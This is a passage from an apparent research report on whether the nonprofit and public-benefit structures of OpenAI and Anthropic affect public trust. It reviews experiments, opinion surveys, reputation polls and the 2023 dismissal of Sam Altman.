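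Ordinary companies can also reduce the suspicion. People became less hostile to profit when Bhattacharjee and colleagues prompted them to think carefully about the long-run incentives it creates. Prompting them to think about the short run had no effect. An AI company without any special structure could therefore explain how much an accident would cost its shareholders. People might then trust it more even if it had not changed how it tests its models.

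### Benefit corporations and investors

*Does Benefit Corporation Status Matter to Investors?* (2021) surveyed 136 investors and 57 business students about benefit corporations, a legal form that resembles Anthropic's. Respondents expected a benefit corporation to behave more responsibly than an ordinary corporation with the same social-responsibility rating. About a third preferred to invest in the benefit corporation even when the ordinary one offered higher returns.

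The investors may expect more than the law requires, since directors can satisfy the duty to balance interests while putting profit first in most decisions. Investors might still be right if founders who choose this legal form tend to be more responsible. But then the form would be a clue to the founders' character, and a less useful one once other companies adopted it to attract the same investors.

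### How far the findings apply to AI companies

Researchers told participants in these experiments about ownership, but people outside the laboratory often do not know it. *Public perceptions of US for-profit, nonprofit, and public hospitals* (Taylor, Franz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 2,569 American adults. Only 29% said that a hospital's ownership had ever been relevant to where they sought care. Of those shown a nonprofit hospital they knew in their own area, 24% identified its ownership correctly, which is worse than guessing among the three options.

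Average trust was also nearly the same for each type of hospital. On a scale from 1 to 4, nonprofit hospitals scored 2.91, public ones 2.85 and for-profit ones 2.83. Among people who had said ownership mattered to them, nonprofit and for-profit hospitals both scored 2.85. This was a survey and not an experiment, but it casts doubt on whether a difference in trust that appears when a researcher points out ownership also persists in ordinary life.

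Suppose that learning about a nonprofit parent raises trust by 0.4 standard deviations, and that one person in five knows about it. Average trust across the population then rises by 0.08 standard deviations. A study that tells every participant about the parent would find an effect five times as large as the actual effect across the population.

According to Taylor and colleagues, Hansmann answered evidence of this kind by arguing that patients with no real choice of hospital have no reason to learn who owns it. This argument applies less to chatbot users, who can switch between chatbots in minutes, than to bystanders, who cannot opt out of the risks whichever chatbot they use. Some hospitals have still made their status known. About three-quarters of respondents correctly identified St. Jude Children's as a nonprofit.

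What people say in a questionnaire may also differ from what they do. Kaiser Permanente, a large nonprofit health care organisation, looked into whether consumers cared about its nonprofit status. Its former chief executive, David Lawrence, told Snibbe that the status made no difference to their decisions. To measure behaviour, Aaker and colleagues asked participants a month later whether they had visited World of Good's website. Among those who had seen the nonprofit version, 27% of the Wall Street Journal group had visited, compared with none of the Detroit Free Press group. But only about half the original participants replied, leaving perhaps 10 to 15 people in each group, and the answers relied on their memory.

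Most of these studies also asked people about organisations they might buy from or invest in. Bhattacharjee and colleagues come closest to the AI case because they asked about harm to society, but none of their scenarios involved a possible catastrophe. Nonprofit ownership could make that risk seem smaller or larger, because people might expect a nonprofit to care more about preventing a disaster but be less able to prevent one.

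Neither of the two labels that most experiments used fits OpenAI or Anthropic well, either. The existing experiments also give little basis for predicting whether someone who learns that a charity controls a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would be reassured or would suspect that the charity is a front.

### An experiment that would fill the gap

Researchers have compared ownership types for hospitals, nursing homes and postal services. *Examining attitudes toward public participation across sectors* used a similar method with 1,000 US residents and a fictional local organisation working on food insecurity. An AI version could describe a fictional developer whose products and safety record stay the same, and randomly assign it one of five structures: an ordinary corporation, a public benefit corporation, a public benefit corporation whose independent trustees elect most directors,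 a public benefit corporation whose directors are appointed by a nonprofit, or a capped-profit business under a nonprofit.

The amount of information participants receive should vary too. One group would see only the name of the structure, another would read the kind of description a company might publish, and a third would also learn who can enforce the arrangement and who can undo it. If trust is well calibrated, it should fall when people learn that investors can abolish a safeguard. Some participants should also read that the company converted from a charity, because people may resent a company that broke a promise more than one that never made it.

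To measure trust, researchers could adapt a question from *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) about whether people trusted the creators of large language models to "put safety over profits". They should also ask what people expect the company to do, such as whether it would delay releasing a profitable model after a worrying test result. Half the participants could read about a danger to the company's users and half about a danger to people who have never used its products. This would show whether ownership affects trust more when the people at risk are bystanders.

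Experiments need to ask about support for regulation separately from trust. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), based on a survey from June 2018, when OpenAI was still an ordinary nonprofit, found that trust in the organisations developing AI did not predict support for developing it. A company's structure could therefore raise trust without changing what people want governments to do. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a December 2025 experiment in which people in seven countries evaluated regulatory proposals with randomly varied features. They tended to prefer public governance to private self-regulation. If asked simply whether to regulate, so many people might say yes that company structure could make no difference to the answers. Asking how many months a government review should last, or how often inspectors should visit, would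 leave more room for differences to appear.

The experiment would have to be much larger than earlier ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual significance level, researchers need roughly 16/d² people in each group, where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. About 64 people per group, as in the Mozilla experiment, is enough to detect an effect of 0.5. An effect of 0.2 takes 400 per group, or 6,000 in total for five structures and three levels of information. Testing whether the extra information changes trust in one structure more than in another takes about twice as many.

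Using a fictional company keeps people's opinions of Sam Altman or ChatGPT out of the results, but those opinions also shape trust in practice. A second experiment could describe OpenAI and Anthropic accurately, then let participants choose a paid subscription to one company's chatbot or send their legislator a message about AI regulation. A month later, the researchers could check whether participants still remember who controls each company and still use the chatbot they chose.

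## Surveys on who should develop and oversee AI

Only one large survey seems to have measured how much Americans trust a nonprofit AI developer. It dates from June 2018, before ChatGPT existed. Later surveys refer to "AI companies" or "private firms", so they measure trust in the industry rather than in any company's unusual legal structure. They still show how little trust a company may start with and whom people would rather rely on.

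### Trust in a nonprofit developer

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford, had the polling firm YouGov survey 2,000 adults for *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They asked how much confidence people had in fifteen organisations "to develop AI in the best interests of the public", with each person rating five. One was a nonprofit AI research organisation, with OpenAI as the example, and 659 people rated it. A pop-up note described OpenAI as a nonprofit "with backing from tech investors that seeks to develop safe AI".

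The percentages below come from GovAI's *Appendix B*, which contains the questionnaire and results. The last column excludes people who answered "I don't know".

| Organisation | Great deal or fair amount of confidence | Little or none | Don't know | Confident, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University researchers | 50 | 35 | 15 | 59 |
| US military | 49 | 38 | 12 | 56 |
| Tech companies in general | 44 | 43 | 12 | 51 |
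| Microsoft | 44 | 45 | 11 | 49 |
| International research body (e.g. CERN) | 41 | 40 | 19 | 51 |
| Amazon | 40 | 48 | 12 | 46 |
| Nonprofit AI research organisation (e.g. OpenAI) | 40 | 37 | 23 | 52 |
| Google | 39 | 47 | 13 | 45 |
| Apple | 37 | 49 | 14 | 43 |
| US civilian government | 30 | 57 | 14 | 34 |
| Facebook | 19 | 68 | 13 | 22 |

Among all respondents, confidence in the nonprofit was no higher than in Amazon or Google, but 23% had no opinion of it, more than for any other organisation on the list. Among those with an opinion, 52% were confident in it, about the same as for tech companies in general and slightly more than for any named company. Each organisation received 500 to 600 opinions, so gaps of up to about six points could be chance, and the nonprofit was clearly ahead of only Apple and Facebook.

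Being a nonprofit therefore seems to have given OpenAI a small advantage at most. Even that may have come from the pop-up note's mention of safety, which people might like in any company, rather than from OpenAI's legal form. The absence of shareholders can't explain much of the table either, because the civilian government has none and did worse than every company except Facebook, which was then in the middle of a scandal over users' data.

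OpenAI added its capped-profit arm nine months later, so the score is useful mainly as history.

### Who should run advanced AI

RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 through its standing panel and weighted the answers to match the population. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports the results. RAND first asked how important it was for "a responsible entity (such as the U.S. government or a non-profit organization)" to oversee the most capable AI systems and monitor their safety. Of those who answered, 48% rated this 10 out of 10, and 78% rated it 6 or higher.

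The next question was whom people would trust most "to manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" and "none of the above", which was the most common answer. Among those who picked a type of institution, more than half picked one of the two partnerships. Private firms and the US government each had moderate support.

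The answer options did not include a nonprofit, although the previous question had given one as an example of a responsible overseer. Respondents who wanted a nonprofit, a university or a panel of experts in charge had little choice but to pick "none of the above". There was also no separate option for a company with a public-benefit charter, so someone who trusted Anthropic because of its Long-Term Benefit Trust would have had to choose "private firms", the same answer as someone who trusted Meta because of its engineers.

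Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as giving no opinion. Many respondents probably did mean that, but others may have distrusted every institution listed. The difference matters to a company with an unusual structure because a good explanation of that structure might persuade people with no opinion, but would probably do less to persuade people who rejected all the institutions.

The question also combines running AI systems with overseeing them. In most industries, companies run the business and governments oversee it, but respondents who wanted the same for AI could express that only by choosing a partnership. This may explain some of the support for partnerships. It would also fit the observation in a commentary from Brookings, a Washington research institute, that people trust neither tech companies nor governments to regulate AI on their own.

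The researchers used a multinomial logit regression to see how people's characteristics related to their preferences. The regression estimates how each characteristic changes the odds of picking a given answer instead of the baseline answer, "none of the above", while holding the other characteristics fixed. A coefficient of b means that one more point on a scale multiplies those odds by e^b.

Each extra point in people's ratings of the importance of oversight multiplied their odds of choosing a multinational partnership by about 1.23 (coefficient 0.208). Someone who rated oversight 10 had 2.8 times the odds of someone who rated it 5. The same five-point difference raised the odds of choosing the US government by about 74% and lowered the odds of choosing private firms by about 38%. If this holds more widely, companies that advertise safety structures may struggle to persuade the people who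 care most about oversight, because those people are the least inclined to leave AI to a private firm.

Each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership in AI was associated with about 11% higher odds of choosing private firms and about 14% higher odds of choosing the US government. Men's odds of choosing private firms were 2.6 times women's. These are correlations, and some may reflect how opinionated people are. For example, people who thought American leadership in AI was important were more likely to choose each of the six answers, including a foreign government, over "none of the above".

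### Who should make the decisions

Anthropic has run a much larger survey, the first in a planned series called Anthropic Public Record. YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Anthropic (2026) reports that 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. The figure was 19% for state and local government, 20% each for the federal government and international bodies, and 43% for independent experts.

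The large sample gives a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points, so sampling error does not explain the companies' last place. But the percentages are shares of all respondents, including those who answered "don't know" or skipped the question, so not all of the other 85% expressed distrust.

Despite low trust in government, 71% of respondents in the same survey said it should be involved in developing and regulating AI. When asked to choose up to three ways to make sure AI serves humanity, 47% chose legal liability for harm, 44% chose putting safety ahead of growth, and 29% chose independent watchdogs with real power. OpenAI and Anthropic say their structures are meant, more or less, to put safety ahead of growth, so there is demand for what they promise. The survey does not show whether a nonprofit parent or a trust would persuade anyone that a company was keeping that promise.

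About 6% of respondents used AI every day both at work and at home. They trusted AI companies more than other respondents did, but 74% of them wanted government involvement, a slightly higher share than in the population as a whole.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in how the public sees AI companies, but it is unlikely to have designed the question to make AI developers look good, because the 15% figure is unflattering to the whole industry. Its interest more plausibly lies in building support for its own policy proposals, which it presents alongside the results. These include mandatory independent safety testing and government power to block or recall dangerous systems. Widespread distrust of AI companies strengthens the case for these proposals, and it does Anthropic little harm because the published results do not rate any company by name.

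The labels may also have affected the answers. Calling experts "independent" gives people a reason to trust them, and the label "AI companies" has no equivalent. This could explain part of the 28-point gap, but probably not why companies also ranked below three levels of government.

### Companies against government

For *AI Toplines* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group, polled 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June 2026. It asked them to choose between two views, that companies should lead on safety standards because they understand the technology best, or that government should have a stronger role because the risks could affect the public and national security. Respondents preferred government-led standards by 62% to 24%, with 14% not sure. This preference was shared by majorities of Democrats (67%), Republicans (61%) and independents (57%).

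Other pairings had similar results. Voters preferred mandatory government review of advanced models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. They preferred mandatory safety measures to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a temporary ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%.

The wording of the question about standards worked against companies. Respondents had to choose whether companies or the government should both write the standards and judge whether companies were meeting them. They could not choose company standards enforced by an outside body, which is closer to what OpenAI's nonprofit board and Anthropic's trustees are meant to provide. Earlier questions had also mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, so respondents already had disasters in mind. The survey used an opt-in panel and had a margin of error of 4.2 points. The government-led option would probably still lead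 with fairer wording, but its 38-point lead might well shrink.

Some of the 62% who chose the government over companies may not trust it, but only consider it the less bad option. In a CBS News poll, two-thirds of Americans thought that US policy certainly or probably would not ensure that AI is used appropriately.

### How the wording changes the results

Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI, got a far more favourable result for companies than Anthropic did. For *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025), Fathom asked 2,036 people between 28 August and 4 September 2025 how much they trusted various groups "to ensure that AI is developed with proper guardrails". Half trusted the technology companies developing AI "a lot" or "some".

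The table compares this with Anthropic's result and with another question from the 2018 survey, about confidence in institutions to manage AI's development and use in the public's interest. The figures are the percentages of respondents who expressed trust or confidence.

| Institution | Manage AI (June 2018) | Ensure proper guardrails (Aug–Sept 2025) | Make decisions about AI (Nov–Dec 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
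| Tech or AI companies | 42 | 50 | 15 |
| Federal government or its agencies | 27 | 42 | 20 |
| Independent experts | – | 56 | 43 |
| Nonprofit organisations | – | 51 | – |

Companies rank ahead of the federal government in the first two columns and behind it in the third. A change in public opinion during the autumn of 2025 is unlikely to explain this, because companies were ahead again in Fathom's next survey, in early 2026. Fathom's *AI Governance* puts companies at 61% and federal agencies at 51%. Both figures are about ten points higher than Fathom had found five months earlier. That is a large rise for such a short time, and it may be partly due to changes in the survey itself.

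Part of the gap between Fathom's and Anthropic's results may come from how they counted responses. Only 20% of Fathom's respondents trusted companies "a lot", which is not far from Anthropic's 15%. But only 22% trusted independent experts "a lot", about half of Anthropic's figure, so counting can't explain the whole gap.

Answers probably also depend on the task named in the question. Building guardrails sounds like a technical job, for which a company's expertise counts in its favour, while deciding how AI is used sounds like power over other people. The 2018 survey shows a milder version of this effect. When the question changed from developing AI to managing its development and use, confidence fell from 39% to 33% for Google, from 44% to 38% for Microsoft and from 40% to 35% for Amazon. Confidence in Facebook, which was already low, rose by two points.

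Survey questions on who should make decisions about AI measure views on legitimacy as well as trust. In early 2026, Fathom asked people to choose between shared decision-making and leaving decisions to companies. Shared decision-making was chosen by 53%, and 35% chose to leave decisions to companies. Yet 61% of the same respondents had said they trusted tech companies, so at least a quarter of the sample trusted the companies but did not choose to leave the decisions to them. Placing a company under a nonprofit parent or a legal trust might do little to change these respondents' minds.

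In a 2018 Brookings survey, half of Americans did not know or would not say who should decide how AI systems are designed and deployed, according to Zhang and Dafoe.

A question about who should have the final say over AI makes respondents choose who gives up control. RAND's respondents liked multinational partnerships when the question mentioned no trade-off. But in Fathom's early-2026 survey, support for international cooperation on AI fell from 47% to 34% when it required the United States to give up some control, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds*. RAND's respondents might have reacted the same way, since 72% of them rated American leadership in AI at 6 out of 10 or higher, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025).

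Support for a policy can depend on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes asking voters twice about a ban on local data centres. When the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, 57% chose the ban, compared with 38% when the alternative was data centres with safety rules.

Giving respondents an easy way to decline can also affect survey results. Only 14% of the institute's respondents were unsure whether companies or the government should lead on standards. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 56% did not feel familiar enough to say whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, while 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. Many people who give a firm answer in a forced choice may have no settled view.

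The public does not appear to trust nonprofits much more than companies. In Fathom's 2025 survey, 51% trusted nonprofits to ensure guardrails and 50% trusted tech companies. 36% had little or no trust in nonprofits, compared with 42% for companies. The question was about nonprofits as overseers, so it does not directly test trust in OpenAI's structure, but nonprofits' advantage is about as small as in 2018. Somewhat more people, 56%, trusted independent experts, which might favour Anthropic's structure if people regarded its trustees as independent. Fathom wants independent bodies to have a larger role in AI governance, so it had a reason to describe them appealingly in its questions.

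### Evidence from other countries

American results may not hold in other countries. Flanders and Nungsari sorted respondents to the World Values Survey into eleven groups by their general values, and the share who thought AI was good for humanity ranged from 49% to 62%. The kinds of trust associated with a favourable view differed between countries, so a company structure that reassures Americans may not reassure people elsewhere. Flanders and Nungsari also cite a 2025 study by Gillespie and colleagues in which trust in AI was often higher in emerging economies than in rich ones.

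According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which uses Ipsos polling in 30 countries, the share of people who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks rose by 12 percentage points in Germany, 10 in France and 5 in Great Britain between 2022 and 2025. People who expect to benefit from AI can still want someone to restrain the companies that develop it.

The best international evidence on who should restrain AI is still the seven-country experiment of December 2025, in which participants preferred public governance. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of British, American and other surveys, similarly finds support for governing AI but low to moderate trust in the institutions involved.

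A 2019 British survey by Cave and colleagues suggests one source of that distrust. As Zhang and Dafoe describe it, a large majority felt unable to influence how AI develops, and many thought tech companies and governments had too much influence. Neither company's structure gives the public much influence. The attorneys general who supervise OpenAI's nonprofit answer only to voters in California and Delaware, and Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors.

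## Surveys on particular AI companies and events

If unusual legal structures won public trust, people should trust OpenAI and Anthropic more than they trust developers with ordinary structures, such as Google, Microsoft and Meta. Pollsters have asked about all these companies by name but have rarely mentioned their structures. The results allow only a rough comparison, because people's opinions of a company also depend on its products, its chief executive and recent news.

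### How many people have heard of the companies

People who have never heard of a company cannot give it credit for its structure. In March 2026, researchers at Caltech gave 2,187 registered voters a list of technology companies and asked which ones they had heard of. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports that 74% had heard of OpenAI, 47% of Anthropic and 15% of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. At least 92% had heard of each of Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Meta. Only 1.8% claimed to know Moros, a company the researchers had made up, so few people were ticking boxes at random.

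More than half of these voters therefore could not have had a view of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and probably far fewer than 47% had heard of the trust itself. The voters who knew of Anthropic were also unrepresentative, since awareness was 20 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, and 26 points higher among people with a postgraduate degree than among those who had not studied beyond high school.

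Many people know a chatbot but not its maker, and someone can use ChatGPT without learning anything about the charity that appoints OpenAI's directors. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) listed products and companies together, and 51% of its 1,690 adults had heard of "Grok (xAI / Elon Musk)", more than three times the share of voters in Caltech's survey who recognised xAI alone. The same share had heard of Claude, and 90% had heard of ChatGPT.

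### Trust in each company

The polling firm Morning Consult regularly asks Americans whether they trust various brands "to do the right thing". *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives the results for March and April 2026. In the table, net trust is the percentage who trust a brand minus the percentage who distrust it, and the fourth column is calculated from the first two.

| Brand | Trust (%) | Distrust (%) | No opinion (%) | Trust among those with an opinion (%) | Change in net trust, April 2025 to April 2026 (points) |
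|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | 38 | 15 | 47 | 72 | +6.0 |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | 37 | 16 | 47 | 70 | −0.6 |
| Anthropic | 17 | 9 | 73 | 65 | +1.4 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 23 | 44 | 58 | −2.2 |
| Meta AI | 38 | 30 | 32 | 56 | −5.0 |

Google and Microsoft, which are ordinary corporations, scored better as brands than OpenAI and Anthropic, which have special structures. Anthropic's score is uncertain because few people had an opinion of it. The score could rest on fewer than 400 answers, in which case it might really be level with Microsoft's. Google and Microsoft also benefit from decades of familiarity, which could make it hard to detect a small advantage that OpenAI and Anthropic get from their structures, though a large one would be easier to see.

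The comparison is slightly unfair to OpenAI because Gemini and Copilot are products, not companies. Morning Consult also asked about ChatGPT, which Americans seem to trust more than OpenAI itself. ChatGPT's net trust was 18 points, compared with 9 for OpenAI and 23 for Gemini.

The last column covers the period when OpenAI completed its restructuring, in October 2025. OpenAI's net trust fell over the year, but by less than Meta AI's, and the average for ten AI brands also fell after October. Laughlin notes that the wider fall coincided with news of layoffs, deepfakes, and privacy and mental-health incidents involving chatbots. If the restructuring reduced trust in OpenAI, the effect was too small to stand out from these other changes.

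A poll in May 2026 was much less favourable to both companies. The advisory firm Veleonis and the pollster co/efficient asked 1,566 registered voters which of eight technology companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) reports that 59% chose none of them or were unsure. Google came first with 10%. Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft had an average net favourability of +20 points, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and X/xAI ranged from −20 to −42.

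The same voters viewed the companies' chief executives negatively: Microsoft's Satya Nadella scored −3, Anthropic's Dario Amodei −33, OpenAI's Sam Altman −51 and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg −66. Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026) describes a CNBC poll in which more than two-thirds of Americans aged 18 to 34 did not trust Amodei to expand the use of AI responsibly. The same was true of Altman, Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai.

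### The Axios Harris reputation ranking

In May 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic ranked 15th and OpenAI 68th in the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of the reputations of America's most visible companies. It was Anthropic's first appearance in the ranking, according to The Washington Times (2026).

Harris's choice of raters probably explains much of the difference from the other polls. Harris had people rate only companies they knew at least somewhat, with about 325 raters for each (Axios, 2026). This leaves out most of the 73% who had no opinion of Anthropic in Morning Consult's poll, so the ranking describes Anthropic's reputation among people who follow the industry more closely than most.

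The ratings also date from 13 February to 3 March 2026, when Anthropic was in the news for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Some raters may have been responding to that news.

The Harris Poll's reputation score includes trust and character but combines them with business prospects and relevance to society, so a company can rank highly without earning especially high marks for trust. In 2026 Harris removed "values" and "good causes", the two attributes closest to the purpose of a public-benefit charter. *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (The Harris Poll, 2026) groups Anthropic with Toyota, Honda and Samsung as companies that have "durable, reliable relationships" with people. Its commentary on the ranking does not mention Anthropic's trustees.

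OpenAI had also ranked 68th in 2024, according to Axios' *X vs. Nvidia* (2024). It was a capped-profit company then and had become a public benefit corporation by the 2026 poll, with no visible drop in rank. But its score was only one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and by 2026 the gap was 12 points. That is a large gap, since fewer than ten points separated first place from 68th in 2024.

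The partisan gap widened for OpenAI, but also for Nvidia, Meta and X, which never had a charitable form. The Harris Poll (2026) attributes the shift to Democrats' worries about jobs and concentrated power, and to the Trump administration's enthusiasm for AI. That seems a better explanation than OpenAI's abandonment of its charitable form or anything else specific to the company. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the 325 raters were split between parties.

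### Anthropic's disputes with the government

In a survey of 1,976 adults on 25 February 2026 for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, 56% said they had heard little or nothing about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic (ITIF, 2026).

Two weeks later, Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) described the dispute to 1,541 registered voters and asked whose side they took. More sided with Anthropic (47%) than with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (31%). Support for Anthropic was 78% among Democrats and 14% among Republicans. This 64-point gap is much larger than the one-point gap in the Axios Harris ranking. The difference may be because Harris had finished most of its interviews before the dispute peaked, and because people can respect a company while disagreeing with it about the military.

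O'Brien (2026), in *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation*, reports that Claude overtook ChatGPT in American phone downloads for the first time during Anthropic's standoff with the Pentagon. Publicity may have produced some of those downloads, but the timing suggests that Anthropic's refusal attracted users.

Change Research described Anthropic's rules on military use to respondents but not its charter or trustees, so they were judging a decision rather than a legal structure. A legal structure could still earn trust, even from people who don't know it exists, if it made directors more willing to make decisions that people admire. A survey could not detect that influence.

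Anthropic fared worse in June, when it was arguing with the government about the safety of a new model. Verasight's respondents preferred the US government to Anthropic as a judge of the model's safety by 30% to 14%, and Republicans did so by 38% to 9%. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) gives the fieldwork dates as 18 to 29 June, but the full survey report gives 18 and 19 June throughout. Verasight published the article on 29 June, so that date is probably a mistake.

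Verasight also asked who should have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety. Of the respondents, 49% chose the government, 15% chose AI companies, and 35% were not sure. Among people who picked a side, 32% chose Anthropic in the first question and 23% chose AI companies in the second. Anthropic may therefore have slightly more support than AI companies in general, but differences in the questions' wording could explain the gap.

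These results seem to conflict with Change Research's, in which 42% of voters said that an AI company should decide how the military uses its technology. Both results may be explained by people siding with whoever wants tighter limits. In March that was Anthropic, but people asked whether a model is safe may have assumed it was the government. If so, public support for a company depends on its position in each dispute.

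In a Verasight survey, only 9% of respondents thought that the regulations AI companies had proposed were primarily meant to protect the public, while 43% thought they were primarily meant to benefit the companies. Another 15% thought both motives mattered equally, and 33% were unsure. The answer that 43% chose included a reason, that companies wanted to block competition, which may have attracted people who had not thought about the question before. Even so, a company that cites its public-benefit purpose when it asks for regulation faces a public in which few people think such proposals are mainly meant to protect them.

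### A test on giving the public a stake

In its survey, Verasight ran a randomised test of support for a proposal to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a fund owned by the American public. It told 841 people that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed it and told 849 others only that "a Senator" had. Support was 64% when Sanders was named and 69% when he was not. Among Republicans, naming him cut support from 59% to 48%.

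The overall difference of five points could be chance in samples of this size. The high support in both groups is more relevant, because it suggests that many people want the public to share in AI companies' profits. OpenAI's Foundation, with its 26% stake, could appeal to the same wish. But the question did not mention any costs, such as losses to pension funds that own the shares, and it offered no "unsure" option. Verasight also did not test different owners, so the survey does not show whether people would like a charity's stake as much as a public fund's.

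### Polls about OpenAI's governance

The best-known poll on OpenAI's governance followed the board's dismissal and reinstatement of Sam Altman in November 2023. The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,238 registered voters on 29 and 30 November. *Americans Believe Sam Altman Saga Underscores Need for Government Regulations* reports that 59% said the leadership turmoil increased the need for government regulation of AI, and 13% said it reduced the need.

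The institute campaigns for regulation and presented the result as support for its cause. The result also doesn't show what people thought had gone wrong. Some may have believed that a nonprofit board had too much power over an important company, and others that it had too little because it could not enforce its decision. Both groups could say that the turmoil increased the need for regulation, as could anyone who already wanted more of it.

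On 18 May 2024 the institute polled another 1,089 voters about OpenAI's new GPT-4o model and the break-up of its team working on long-term risks. AIPI's *Americans Concerned About ChatGPT-4o Launch, Support Federal Legislation* reports that 59% again said events at OpenAI increased the case for regulation. The same figure for two quite different events suggests a general wish for regulation more than a judgement on either event.

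In the same poll, 52% had an unfavourable opinion of OpenAI, while 54% had a favourable opinion of Microsoft and 61% of Google. But the institute had first shown people videos of the new model and told them that the departing head of the safety team accused OpenAI of putting products first. The 52% therefore measures opinion of OpenAI after people heard criticism of it, and they were given no comparable bad news about Microsoft or Google.

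After learning about the criticism concerning the safety team, 47% of voters said they viewed OpenAI less favourably, 44% said it made no difference, and 9% said they viewed the company more favourably. People are not good at reporting how much news has changed their minds, but the split suggests that evidence of neglected safety work matters to many voters.

No pollster appears to have asked a representative sample about OpenAI's restructuring of 2024 to 2025 or the trial of 2026. The technology site HackerNoon polled its readers in *Should OpenAI Be Allowed to Become a For-Profit Company?* Of 505 votes, 33% were in favour, 24% were against, and 10% were in favour only with strict safeguards. The remaining 32% came from people with no stake in the matter. Readers chose whether to vote, and HackerNoon's readers are hardly typical of the public.

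During the trial, Echo Group (2026), an AI vendor, asked 137 Americans what concerned them most about whether anyone could control profit motives in AI development. For 45%, it was companies putting profits ahead of safety, and for 35%, it was too much power in a few hands. The sample is too small to show which concern is more common in the population, and the question did not cover whether OpenAI should have changed its structure or who should have won the trial.

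This is a serious gap in the evidence. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 was the clearest case of an AI company loosening limits it had presented as protection for the public, and polls before and after it could have measured whether people knew or cared. Comparing OpenAI's general ratings from before and after is a poor substitute.

### The reasons people give

In spring 2026 the consultancy Slingshot Strategies had 1,087 adults speak their survey answers into a microphone. One question was whether they had strong feelings about any of six named companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Most polls make people choose from a list of answers, so respondents can't bring up a company's structure unless the pollster includes it.

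Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) reports that most people had little to say because they did not know enough to tell the companies apart. Those with opinions talked about ethical conduct, privacy and surveillance, and whether companies put profit ahead of the public good. Several praised Anthropic for its position on military and surveillance uses. Asked later about the dispute, one man said that "OpenAI are traitors to humanity and Anthropic should get a medal".

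Legal structure is not among the themes Slingshot describes. A few people may have mentioned it, since the summary does not cover every answer, but it cannot have been a common reason. Some people raised concerns about profit unprompted, so they care about the problem these structures are supposed to solve. They seem to look at a company's actions to judge whether it has solved that problem.

Other polls had similar results. In Morning Consult's survey of 1,048 adults in May 2026, 31% agreed that AI companies prioritise profit over the public good, and only 13% agreed that the companies are sincerely interested in limiting the harm their products do. In Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, based on an online survey of 1,000 adults in August 2026, 55% said that slowing AI development would increase their trust in AI models. Respondents may overestimate how much their trust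 would increase, but they could at least see whether a company had slowed down.

People sometimes judge a company by its owner. When Slingshot asked people about Musk's ownership of Grok, their answers depended more on what they already thought of Musk than on the chatbot. The directors of OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's trustees are much less famous, so learning that they are in charge would tell most people very little.

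## What the 2023 dismissal of Sam Altman and the 2026 trial showed

Surveys cannot show whether a nonprofit's board can overrule the people who run its business. OpenAI's board tried to do so in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman, but he returned five days later. Witnesses gave more details under oath in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial.

### Five days in November 2023

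In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit had six directors. Three worked at the company: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, AI policy researcher Helen Toner and technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. On 17 November, Sutskever and the outside directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Brockman as chair of the board.

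OpenAI's directors did not need anyone's permission to dismiss Altman. According to TIME, they had no fiduciary duty to increase profits for shareholders, under a structure Altman had helped design. Investors valued the business at more than $80 billion but had no vote on who ran it. Microsoft, the largest investor, heard about the decision only shortly before the public did.

The board said it had lost confidence in Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but it gave no examples. Toner gave some on a podcast in May 2024. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI's employees did not have this information when they chose between supporting Altman and supporting the board.

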